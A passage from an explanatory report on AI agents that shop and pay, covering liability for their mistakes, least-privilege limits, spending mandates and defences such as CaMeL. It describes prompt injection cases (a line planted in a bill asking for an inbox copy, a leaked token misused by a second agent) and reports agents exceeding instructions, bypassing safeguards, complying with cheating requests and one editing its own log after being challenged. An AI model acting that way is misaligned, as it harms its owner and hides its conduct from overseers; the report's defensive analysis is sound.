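A retailer can still influence an independent agent through the design of its page. In Allouah and colleagues' mock store, an "Overall Pick" badge from the store raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label reduced the same 10% to about 8% or 9%, but sponsorship often buys a higher position too, which can outweigh the label's effect. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to a product's score and the label subtracts only 0.135,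 so a seller who pays for that move still roughly triples the odds of a sale.

### Are agents as bad with money as children?

Agents are already good at some things that careful adults find tedious. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, the newest models almost never broke a simple instruction about budget, color or brand, and an agent will look for a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk even when the sale is worth little. It is still unknown whether agents get better value than a careful adult. The only human shoppers compared with agents here are the 30 people in Cherep and colleagues' study, who were choosing for a survey and not spending their own money.

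Some of the agents' mistakes look childish, such as taking the first thing on offer and perhaps filling a shop with candles. But a ten-year-old who already had a snowboard would be unlikely to forget it when choosing a present, and wouldn't tell customers to pay into an imaginary account. Most children also wouldn't explain why a discount makes no sense and then bring it back the same week. These failures come from missing information, poor memory and invented facts, and have little to do with understanding money. An owner can therefore do more about them by supplying a list of possessions or requiring a check than by waiting for the agent to mature.

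Developers have since released successors to all the models in the 2025 experiments, and Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year. Progress has been uneven, though. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) still found a strong bias toward the first option, and its agents' responses to marketing did not fully match people's. Updates can also change an agent's habits, so an owner may have to learn them again. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

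When an agent makes a single purchase with a price limit, poor judgment usually costs only a few dollars. Open-ended jobs are riskier because small misjudgments add up, as they did with Luna's candles, and because the agent may have no price limit, as with the $31,000 sponsorship at Davos. The agent also has its own running costs. A cap on Cass's payment card, for example, wouldn't have limited its AI bill.

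## Who answers for the loss

The first premise of the argument from children is that children cannot answer for what they lose, and agents are no more able to. A court can't make an agent repay $500, because the agent owns nothing and the law doesn't recognize it as a person. In the United States, the person who gave the agent a login usually bears the loss.

### What accountability adds to trust

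A bookkeeper who could be dismissed or sued has a reason to check an account number twice even when nobody is watching, and an employer who sues may get the money back. Neither threat applies to an AI agent, so its owner has to rely on how well it works and on whatever limits are placed on it.

Patel's remark that agents have "no fear of consequences" is therefore literally true, but the people who build and use them do face consequences. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

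Companies have had little success in blaming the software. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies also can't defend themselves by saying they were surprised. In negligence law, a company can be liable for a kind of harm that someone could have foreseen, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. The press has reported many cases of agents exceeding their instructions, so a company that lets an agent manage its database ought to know that the agent might delete something.

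Consequences improve an agent's behavior only if they fall on somebody who can change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault in a popular agent sends 25 payments of $500 to the wrong people every day, or about $4.6 million a year, and that the developer could fix it for $1 million. A developer that had to refund its users would fix the fault. If the users bear the losses, about 9,000 people a year lose $500 each, and none of them can repair the model. The developer then risks only its reputation, and perhaps not much of that, because many users will blame themselves or their bank.

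It is still unclear how much a user can recover from the company that runs the agent. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's advice to clients, places the "real risk" in disputes between users and these companies rather than between users and banks.

A stranger harmed by an agent may first have trouble finding out whose agent it was. Blycha and colleagues note that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to connect to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a person or company, and because they designed it, they have an interest in making the gap look large. The gap is small in banking, because a bank knows whose login it received. But the gym member whose place Andrew's agent canceled might never have learned why it disappeared.

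### What the law does for children

In most of the United States, people under 18 can cancel most contracts they make, though usually not contracts for necessities such as food. A shop that sells a games console to a 12-year-old may therefore have to take it back. Parents generally don't have to pay for what a child agreed to alone, and where state law makes them pay for damage a child does on purpose, it often caps the amount. An adult usually controls a child's savings as a joint owner or custodian. Banks also offer some parental controls. Wells Fargo's *We’re Updating Our Zelle® Transfer Service Addendum* (2025), for example, introduced them for minors who use Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts.

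Unlike a child, an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't make a contract of its own or cancel one for being immature. The law generally treats an agent's order as its user's. If an agent orders a console, its owner is therefore worse off in this respect than a parent whose child does the same. The difference is sensible because the law protects children from their own inexperience, while the owner of an agent is usually an adult who chose to use it.

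The family loses much of its advantage if the child uses a parent's bank login. The official commentary on US electronic payments gives the example of a family member who receives a card with permission to make transfers and then exceeds that permission. The account owner is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A parent who gives a teenager the bank password is therefore in much the same position as someone who gives it to an agent, which is a reason not to share it with either.

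### Does agency law apply?

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as employees and real estate agents. It can bind an employer to a purchase that an employee had permission to make, and sometimes to one that the employee only appeared to have permission to make. The Restatement of Agency, the standard American summary of this law, describes agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't give legal consent, so it isn't an agent in this sense. Scholars disagree about how useful agency law still is when the agent is an AI.

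In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, how often it has to report back or whether it may pass work to other agents. Agency law has long dealt with such problems, because human agents also know things their employers don't, have to use discretion and may be disloyal. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. He concludes that society needs new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on who is liable.

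Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also think it is a mistake to manage software with incentives and penalties designed for people, but they are more optimistic. They take a list of harms from agency law, then look for ways to prevent them through software design. Much of their confidence rests on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. If a bank's API offers no way to change a customer's address, an agent using it can't do so, however it interprets its instructions.

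The disagreement is sharpest over monitoring. Desai and Riedl reply to Kolt that software can be easier to monitor than a person, and that better monitoring would reduce the advantage an agent gets from knowing more than its user. But they acknowledge that computer science has no equivalent of the duties of loyalty that human agents owe. They want developers to train models to follow these duties, which would address the worry that a shopping agent may be working for the retailer.

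Recent incidents suggest that Desai and Riedl are right about what monitoring can do, but people don't always monitor in time. AISI stopped its runs quickly once it noticed strange traffic, but by then the agents had been acting on the live internet for three days. OpenAI overlooked its model's borrowed tokens for months.

Restrictions built into other companies' systems depend on how well those systems are built, and the gym's system let one customer cancel another's booking. An agent that logs in through a browser with its owner's password doesn't use an API, so the API's limits don't apply. Kolt's doubts therefore seem better founded for the kind of access that worries critics most.

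### An agent sends $500 to the wrong person

Suppose a woman gives an agent her bank username and password and asks it to send $500 to her roofer. The agent picks the wrong person from her list of payees, and she notices that evening. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under US consumer rules, in this case and some variations.

| What happened | Who probably bears the $500 loss |
|---|---|
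| A thief stole her bank password, and she reported the transfer in time | The bank |
| The agent had her login and paid the wrong person | The customer |
| The agent made the payment after she had told the bank to block its access | The bank |
| A thief used a password that the agent had leaked | Open to dispute |
| The agent paid by credit card for goods that never arrived | The shop or the card company |
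| The agent paid by credit card for the wrong goods, which arrived as ordered | The customer, unless she can return them |

She probably can't stop the payment. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026) lets customers cancel a transfer to another customer's account until the day before its scheduled date, but not an immediate one. If the agent had scheduled the payment for two days later, she would have had time to catch the mistake. The standard limit on such transfers is $3,500 a day, so the agent could have lost seven times as much.

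Next, she could report the payment as unauthorized. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit consumers' losses from unauthorized transfers. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines these as transfers that someone else makes "without actual authority" and that don't benefit the customer. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave an "access device", unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. An access device needn't be a physical object, and Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective in May, lists a username and password as an example.

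So it doesn't help her that she never asked the agent to pay this person. She gave it the login, and the bank carried out a request that arrived with a valid login. Software that hides the password from the language model probably makes no difference, since she still gave it to the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers the question between customer and bank "largely settled", with the customer responsible unless she had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's requests or the bank broke its own security procedures.

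Other lawyers are less certain. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that AI tools could "dramatically increase bank liability" under the same rules. *Agentic AI Payments* (Goldberg and Lynham, 2026), a white paper written with the Consumer Bankers Association, says only that the limits on consumers' losses "may not apply" when agents are involved.

The exception covers a "person" who received the login, and software isn't a person, but the customer still seems to bear the loss. A transfer is unauthorized only if "a person other than the consumer" made it. If the agent isn't a person, then arguably only the customer made the transfer, so it wasn't unauthorized. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person, the exception applies because the customer gave it the login. Regulators haven't yet applied the test to AI agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells tools for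 handling payment disputes.

### What the banks' terms add

Banks have begun to address the question in their contracts. Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its terms in November. Citi warns customers against using other companies' agents in their accounts, and if a customer does, it treats whatever the agent does as "authorized by You". The customer is responsible even for actions that "exceed the authority granted by you", though Citi adds "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi also makes the customer responsible for monitoring the agent.

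Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that, from November 24, requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank's May agreement already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed to use an account, "including those you did not want or intend".

Bank of America's rule on shared logins refers to "another person" and doesn't mention software. It makes the customer responsible for everything that person does, "even if he or she exceeds your authorization". National Law Review quotes a more general warning from the bank that customers who share their credentials are "responsible for activity resulting from that access".

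These terms are hard on customers, but banks can argue that they guard against false claims. A bank that receives a valid login can't see what the customer told the agent. If it had to refund every mistake, a dishonest customer who regretted a payment could blame the agent. A signed record of what the customer approved would help settle such disputes. But under Citi's terms, a customer could prove that the agent broke her instructions and still bear the loss.

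A contract can't take away consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. This could matter if an agent leaks a password, as Cass did to George. Citi claims it can treat what a thief then does with the password as authorized by the customer. The customer could reply that she never gave the thief anything, so the exception for shared logins doesn't apply. Her case would be weaker if the thief used prompt injection to make the agent itself send the money, because she did give the agent the login.

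By contrast, if a thief steals a login that the customer hasn't shared and uses it to transfer money, Bank of America promises that she will lose nothing. She must report the transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it. Sharing the login can therefore leave the customer to bear a loss that the bank would otherwise have covered.

She can still ask the recipient to return the $500. A recipient generally has no right to keep money sent by mistake, but if they refuse, she may have to go to small claims court. She should also tell the bank at once that the agent no longer has permission, and change her password, because she is responsible for any further transfers it makes until she notifies the bank. In American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*, an interviewee named Chen warns of people "losing all of their funds and not knowing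 how to get the relief".

### If the agent pays by card

A credit card gives her more ways to get out of a bad purchase. Goodwin explains that a credit card payment counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the customer's own conduct makes it reasonable to think someone is acting for her, so it arguably covers an agent that oversteps its instructions. But credit card law lets her dispute a purchase if she doesn't accept the goods or the seller doesn't deliver them as agreed. If the agent pays $500 to a shop that sends nothing, she has a good case even though the agent had permission to pay.

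She has a weaker case if the agent ordered the wrong thing. DWT's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives two examples, a flight with too many connections and the wrong fancy bag, and predicts that unhappy customers will seek refunds through returns or chargebacks. In a chargeback, the card company takes the payment back from the seller. A successful one would move the loss to a shop that supplied exactly what the agent ordered. That seems unfair, because the shop couldn't have known that the customer wanted a different bag.

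American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger. The magazine doesn't say which agents or mistakes qualify, or how much a customer can claim, so the conditions are worth checking before relying on this protection. Because it applies to credit card purchases, it wouldn't recover $500 that an agent had sent from a checking account.

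### The European Union and Britain

According to Chargeflow, neither the EU nor the UK had a law in force in November 2026 specifically for purchases by agents, and the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act is expected to be the first. Until then, general payment law applies. Banks in both places normally have to refund a payment the customer didn't authorize, but a customer who deliberately breaks the rules on keeping a password safe can lose this protection. Someone who gives an agent a bank password could therefore face much the same problem as in the United States.

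It would be safer for an agent to pay through a licensed payment company. Customers can let such a company start payments from their account without sharing their password, so the agent wouldn't need the full login. They also keep their right to a refund if a payment is unauthorized. But it would still be unclear whether a payment to the wrong roofer was unauthorized if the customer had approved payments in general but not that one.

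European banks also have to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before they send most transfers in euros, and large UK banks run a similar check. Citi's US terms warn that a transfer may be final even if the number belongs to someone other than the named payee. A name check would catch a mistyped account number, unless the agent clicks past the warning. It wouldn't catch an agent that chose the wrong person from a list, because that person's name and number would match.

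The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against the developer of defective software. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale when they judge whether it is defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A family might have a claim if a faulty agent deleted their photos, but the woman who lost $500 would have to rely on other law.

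### How delegation changes the person who delegates

Some customers may prefer not to know how their agent gets results. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it.

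About 95% of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules about what to report, about 75% were honest. When they only had to choose a general goal for it, on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. Choosing profit let them benefit from a lie without spelling it out. The machines were simple programs, not language models, so the drop in honesty reflects what people were willing to ask for.

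In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a person or a language model. They didn't consistently request more cheating from the models than from people. But most people refused a plain request to cheat, while the models usually complied. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance, but usually didn't eliminate it. Developers have long since replaced these GPT-4-generation models, so today's agents may comply more or less often.

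A rule that makes users pay for their agents' mistakes gives them a reason to write careful instructions, but only when the loss would be their own. In the die-rolling task, participants gained from lying at someone else's expense. Andrew was in a similar position when he asked whether his agent could move him up the gym class waitlist, since the person who lost a place was a stranger.

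## Limiting what an agent can reach and spend

The owner of an agent usually bears the loss when something goes wrong, so the owner has good reason to limit that loss in advance. The owner can do this without knowing whether the agent is more like a toddler or a new employee. Computer scientists worked out the main rule for ordinary programs half a century ago.

### The least access that does the job

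*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (page reproduced in *Principles*, Levchenko's 2017 slides for a computer security course). A privilege is anything the system lets a program do, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The wording also implies a time limit, because no privileges are necessary once the job is done.

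Their main reason was that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check afterwards. If only one of the five programs on a family's computer can make payments, the family knows which one to check when money goes missing.

Wagner (2011), in lecture notes for another security course, compares least privilege to the watertight compartments of a ship, which keep one leak from sinking it. He says the principle can reduce the harm from failures but doesn't make them less likely. It does prevent some failures, since an agent that can't send email will never send an embarrassing one. But its main benefit is limiting harm, which is especially useful when nobody has measured the agent's reliability. A $150 spending limit applies whether a stranger tricked the agent, the agent overstepped its instructions or it chose badly.

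### The confused deputy

Least privilege is harder to apply to a program that works for several people at once. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and choose the file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

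The compiler had permission to change that file, so the operating system allowed the change. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the company and the customer, and it had no way to indicate which it was using. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

An AI agent that reads a stranger's review while holding its owner's card is in much the same position. The stranger can't charge the card but can try to get the agent to do it. In his slides *Agentic Security* (2026), John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads work on agents at the software security organization OWASP, describes a coding agent with a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. While handing over a task, the coding agent accidentally passes the token to a second agent that should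 have had less access. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private project public, and the token lets that agent do so.

Hardy's remedy was a system built on capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that each prove the right to access one thing. Tymshare's customer would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the file where the notes would go, and the customer had no ticket for the billing file. A card that works at only one shop is a similar ticket. But tickets protect a language model less well than a compiler, because one piece of text can influence how the model uses every ticket it holds. A stranger may still persuade an agent with tickets for both an inbox and a card to misuse either one, so it is safer to give an agent only a few tickets at a time.

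### Least agency

In December 2025 OWASP published a list of the ten main security risks of agents, with contributions from hundreds of people (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The third entry is the abuse of identity and privileges. The list also introduced a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks (TechRepublic, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*).

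Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, while least agency limits how much it may decide. Suppose two agents each have a $150 card for the same grocery shop. One may order only the items on a list, once a week, and stops if something is sold out. The other may plan the meals, replace missing items, and keep ordering until the money runs out. Neither can lose more than $150, but the second has many more ways to waste it. An owner who already knows what to cook should use the first.

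This extension is most useful against overreach, where an agent's access allows something its owner never intended, as in the gym case. Software can easily enforce some parts of it, such as limits on how many orders an agent places, how long it runs and which tools it can use. Sotiropoulos recommends such controls. Other parts, such as "don't improvise", exist only as instructions that the model may lose or ignore.

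### What each control stops

TechRepublic reports that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or a system, which makes it hard to tell who did what. Giving each agent its own identity solves this problem. A commentary in SC Media argues that financial companies should be able to tell the customer, the app and the particular agent apart. A bank could then set a lower limit for the agent than for its owner, or shut the agent off without locking the owner out. But a separate identity doesn't limit the agent by itself, because an agent with all of its owner's rights can do just as much damage under its own name.

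*AI Agents Security*, a post on a software blog, recommends that a shop treat its own shopping agent as an outsider with the same rights as the customer, much as a prison lets a lawyer visit an inmate without trusting the lawyer to be on the prison's side. If someone persuades the agent to look up another customer's orders, the attempt fails because the customer using the agent can't see them either. This protects the shop and its other customers, but it does much less for that customer, because the agent can still do everything the customer can, including ordering on a stored card. An agent's owner therefore needs a stricter rule that gives the agent fewer rights than the owner has.

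An agent with read-only access to an account can't use it to buy, delete or send anything, but it could still pass on what it reads some other way. If it can read an email inbox, it may also be able to reset passwords.

A short-lived token that allows one action on one service limits the harm if it leaks. For example, a token might let an agent add items to a basket at one shop for 15 minutes. A thief couldn't use it at a bank, or anywhere after it expired. The agent could still add the wrong items while the token was valid.

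Access often lasts much longer than this. In the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a user who approved an agent's access weeks ago and now asks it only to search. The agent may still be able to get a valid token for checkout, and the shop can't know about today's instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this kind of problem. They wanted systems to check every access and were skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

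Hiding a password from the model prevents leaks like the one Cass made to "George", but a hidden login still gives the agent its owner's authority. The compiler at Tymshare, for example, caused damage without revealing any password.

A dedicated account or a single-use card caps the financial loss and hides the owner's main account number from shops. It doesn't prevent bad purchases below the cap. The cap also fails if the account has an overdraft or refills automatically from the owner's savings.

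A spending limit is more reliable if the bank or seller enforces it than if it is only in the agent's prompt. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* describes a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent bypassed its safeguards and spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A $20 cap enforced by the bank would have blocked the payment, regardless of what had gone wrong inside the agent. SC Media's commentary warns of a similar weakness at brokers, whose servers may not enforce the order limit shown on the customer's screen.

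A spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. *Your money, their agent*, by the accounting firm KPMG, lists a series of small transfers just under a threshold as a warning sign. If the bank limits each payment to $150 but doesn't limit the number of payments, an agent can spend $2,980 in 20 payments of $149. Even with a well-designed limit, the bank can't tell whether the agent bought the right groceries.

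A log helps people work out what happened. According to SC Media, it should show what the customer asked for, what the agent attempted and what went through. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, since one of the agents in AISI's tests altered its earlier activity after somebody challenged it. Instantly revoking the agent's access prevents further losses. But neither measure can prevent the first loss, because somebody has to notice the problem before revoking access, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

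### Payment networks as a point of control

Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, would like to use some of these limits to govern agents in general. Writing on a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views, he argues that payments are easy to count and pass through a few companies that can observe and block them. Governments already use these companies to enforce sanctions and fight money laundering.

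He suggests that regulators could require people to register wallets controlled by agents, cap the value or number of payments from them, and restrict what the money can be spent on. In high-risk situations, authorities could cut agents off altogether. People's own payments would face no new restrictions. He adds that regulators could relax the rules if fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated.

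Denton goes further and claims that AI systems can't act at a meaningful scale without access to money. This seems too strong, since an agent can delete a database or send private emails to strangers without paying anybody. His proposal also depends on payment companies knowing when an agent is paying. If an agent types in its owner's card number, the payment may look like any other. This is another reason to give agents their own identities.

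### A signed record of what the agent may buy

A spending mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what price. In 2025, Google published the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for such records. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second version, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away.

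Suppose a woman wants her agent to buy groceries while she is at work, from one shop and for no more than $150. The agent drafts these rules, and she reviews them on a screen that no language model controls. Once she approves, AP2 records the rules in two "open" mandates, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Both identify her agent by its public key, a number others can use to verify the agent's signature, so no other agent can use the mandates.

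The agent then fills a basket, and the shop signs the contents and the price. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, which authorize that basket and amount. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the signed basket. If anyone changes the basket, the code no longer matches and the payment should fail.

| What the record contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Her rules for the goods and the payment | She or her agent's provider, once she has approved | The shop and the company that supplies her payment details |
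| The final basket and price | The shop | The shop, against the mandate it receives |
| Authorization to buy that basket | The agent, within her rules | The shop |
| Authorization to pay that amount | The agent, within her rules | The company that supplies her payment details |

If the checks succeed, the company that supplies the user's payment details issues a credential for this purchase, and the shop's payment processor checks that the credential matches the basket. A user who stays for the whole purchase approves the finished basket and the total, so the agent doesn't need to sign for her. UCP (2026), the documentation of a shopping standard that can carry these records, explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how both can serve as evidence in a dispute.

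The signatures don't show that the agent chose well. Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2 protects a transaction after signing, but product pages and messages can mislead the agent before it signs. If a seller's page persuades the agent to add a $60 bottle of olive oil and the total stays below $150, every signature will be valid. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2, rated eight as high in at least one type of setup, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They built their own test system because no complete public version of AP2 was available, so the attacks are possible, but nobody knows how common they would be.

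In Luitel's example of another gap, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Luitel proposes giving every task a random reference number that travels with each request and appears in every company's records.

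AP2 can supply some of this evidence, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep their records, or how anyone can retrieve them later. A Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but wouldn't expressly require those records to link up across companies. A mandate can stop a purchase only if the seller insists on seeing one, so the agent can still buy the shirt from a shop that accepts an ordinary login and a stored card.

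### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

Mandates limit what a misled agent can buy. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to stop strangers from steering the agent in the first place. CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A "quarantined" model reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

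Suppose a user asks the agent to send the total of her last grocery bill to her husband. The plan is to find the bill, extract the total and email it to his address. A thief has planted a line in the bill asking for a copy of the whole inbox. The quarantined model may well try to follow this instruction, but it can't send anything, and the plan has no step that copies the inbox. If the planted text causes the husband's address to be replaced with the thief's, the software can detect that the new address came from an email and block the message.

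Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with attacks hidden in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found it substantially more secure than simpler defenses, such as restricting the agent's tools or marking untrusted text, and describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest". That loss will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

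An agent using CaMeL completes somewhat fewer tasks than it would without the defense. The losses are probably greatest on tasks where the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. For example, it is hard to plan in advance for "follow the return instructions on the shop's website", because the steps are in text that CaMeL doesn't trust. But an agent that follows whatever steps it finds on a website is also the easiest to attack, so some of the lost tasks may be ones the owner shouldn't have delegated.

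CaMeL can't verify whether the text it reads is true. If the plan is to buy the printer with the best reviews, fake reviews can still determine which one the agent buys. The privileged model could also misinterpret the user's request and write a bad plan, even if no attacker is involved. In both cases, a spending limit caps how much money the agent can lose.

### The same agent with $40,000 and with $150

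The woman who wants groceries could give her agent the full login to a bank account holding $40,000, or a card with a $150 limit that works only at the grocery shop and doesn't refill automatically. The agent runs on the same model and gets the same instructions either way, so its chance of making a mistake is roughly the same.

| | Full bank login | $150 card for one shop |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | $40,000, plus any overdraft | $150 |
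| Who could receive the money | Anyone the bank can pay | The grocery shop |
| What the agent could see at the bank | Balances, past payments and payees | Nothing |
| What she must do to stop it | Change her password and notify the bank | Cancel the card |

The maximum loss is about 267 times as large with the bank login. A daily limit on transfers might slow the loss. At $3,500 a day, emptying the account would take 12 days, which would give her time to notice. But a full login may offer other ways to pay that the limit doesn't cover.

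If an agent with the login emptied the account once in every 1,000 shopping trips, an agent with the card would have to waste its whole $150 on more than one trip in four to lose as much on average, and she would have stopped using it long before it failed that often.

The card's advantage shrinks if she refills it without checking what the agent bought. At $150 a week, she could lose $7,800 in a year. A spending cap works best if she checks the receipts before adding money, though she can do this after the groceries arrive.

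The card also protects less than its limit suggests. Her account at the shop may have another card saved, which a logged-in agent could use instead. If the shop sells gift cards, a thief could have the agent buy some and email the codes, which would defeat the restriction to one shop. She should remove the saved card and, if the shop allows it, block gift card purchases.

Private data is a bigger problem, because no spending limit applies to it. Her account with the shop contains her address, delivery times and a list of everything she has bought, which may reveal an illness, a pregnancy or when the house is empty. If the agent can also read her email to find recipes, a stranger might get hold of much more. The card also won't prevent the agent from ordering food that someone in the family is allergic to. She could also owe more than $150 if the agent signs her up for a subscription, since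 she may still have to pay after the card is declined.

### Payments that nobody can take back

The limit should be lower still when an agent uses cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that banks can halt suspicious payments, freeze accounts and often reverse a transfer sent to the wrong person. A blockchain, the shared record on which cryptocurrency runs, has no central authority that can do this, and nobody can erase a transaction once the network has accepted it. The recipient may also be hard to identify because accounts aren't tied to real names.

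Suppose people recover, on average, half of the money their agents misspend by card and none of what they misspend in cryptocurrency. Based on those averages, an owner who can afford to lose $75 could set a limit of $150 on the card but only $75 on the wallet. But she might recover nothing from the card, so she shouldn't set its limit above $75 either.

A cryptocurrency wallet also has no bank to enforce the limit. Whoever has the private key can normally send everything in the wallet, so the limit is the balance, which strangers can raise by sending funds, as Lobstar Wilde's owner discovered. An owner can keep a small separate wallet for the agent and regularly move out any surplus. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and can hold money, could also release a fixed amount each day. But people generally can't change a smart contract once it is on the blockchain, so a mistake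 in the limit might be permanent.

Denton thinks authorities would still have some control, because most economic activity depends on the regulated financial system and agents would need to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. He expects this control to concentrate in exchanges and in the companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value. Marino and Juels agree that exchanges can be points of control, but they list several ways around them, such as exchanges with weak identity checks and services that hide where money came from. For someone whose agent has sent $5,000 to a stranger, this control helps only if somebody identifies the money before the stranger exchanges it for ordinary money.

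The same caution applies to wire transfers. An owner should base a limit on how likely she is to get the money back, whatever the technology.

### Will people put up with narrow access?

An agent with little access can't do much. A card for one grocery shop can't be used at a cheaper one nearby, and an agent that can't read email won't find last month's receipt. Luitel's shirt shopper deliberately gave up convenience, but many people will want the agent to finish the job.

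*AI Agents Security* answers this objection by saying that an agent with access only to a customer's past orders and basket can already do something useful. One reader replied in the comments that people will want their agents to see whatever they see, and that he expects development teams to allow it. His example is asking an agent to find drills with no reviews that complain of overheating. Language models are ideal for this task, but it exposes the agent to text written by strangers, which is more dangerous if the same session also handles the customer's account. The blog's author largely agreed, and suggested having one agent read the reviews and another choose the drill.

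There is little systematic evidence about how people configure their agents. TechRepublic says that many agents inherit human or system credentials, but gives no figure. O'Reilly found exposed OpenClaw installations, which shows that some owners are careless, but not how many. Huerta describes more cautious companies that allow agents to do little beyond retrieving and drafting. It would help to know how many Muse or Dots users loosen the original settings, and whether they later tighten them again.

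An agent's access is still likely to widen. Owners notice immediately when a permission is too narrow, because the task fails, but they may not discover that one is too broad until something goes wrong. They therefore get frequent reminders to loosen permissions and hardly any to tighten them. Saltzer and Schroeder used the same difference in how quickly people notice mistakes to argue that systems should refuse access unless somebody has explicitly granted it.

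The inconvenience may be smaller than people fear. Suppose the $150 card causes a problem on one weekly shopping trip in ten, and each problem takes five minutes to fix. The owner would spend 26 minutes a year fixing problems, and the maximum loss would fall from $40,000 to $150. Many owners would accept that, though someone who uses an agent for dozens of different errands a day might not.

An owner can also widen one kind of access without widening the rest. If the grocery shop is too expensive, she can give the agent a card that works at any supermarket but keeps the $150 limit, so it can look for lower prices. If one week's shopping will cost $220 because guests are coming, she can raise the limit for that week and have it drop back automatically. Neither change requires giving the agent her bank password.

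## Asking a person to approve, and when that fails

A spending limit can't catch the wrong food in a grocery order, but a person who sees the order before it goes through might. Human approval means the agent can't take an action until a person allows it. How well this protects against mistakes depends on what the person sees, how often the agent asks, and whether the person still reads the requests.

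### How a request works

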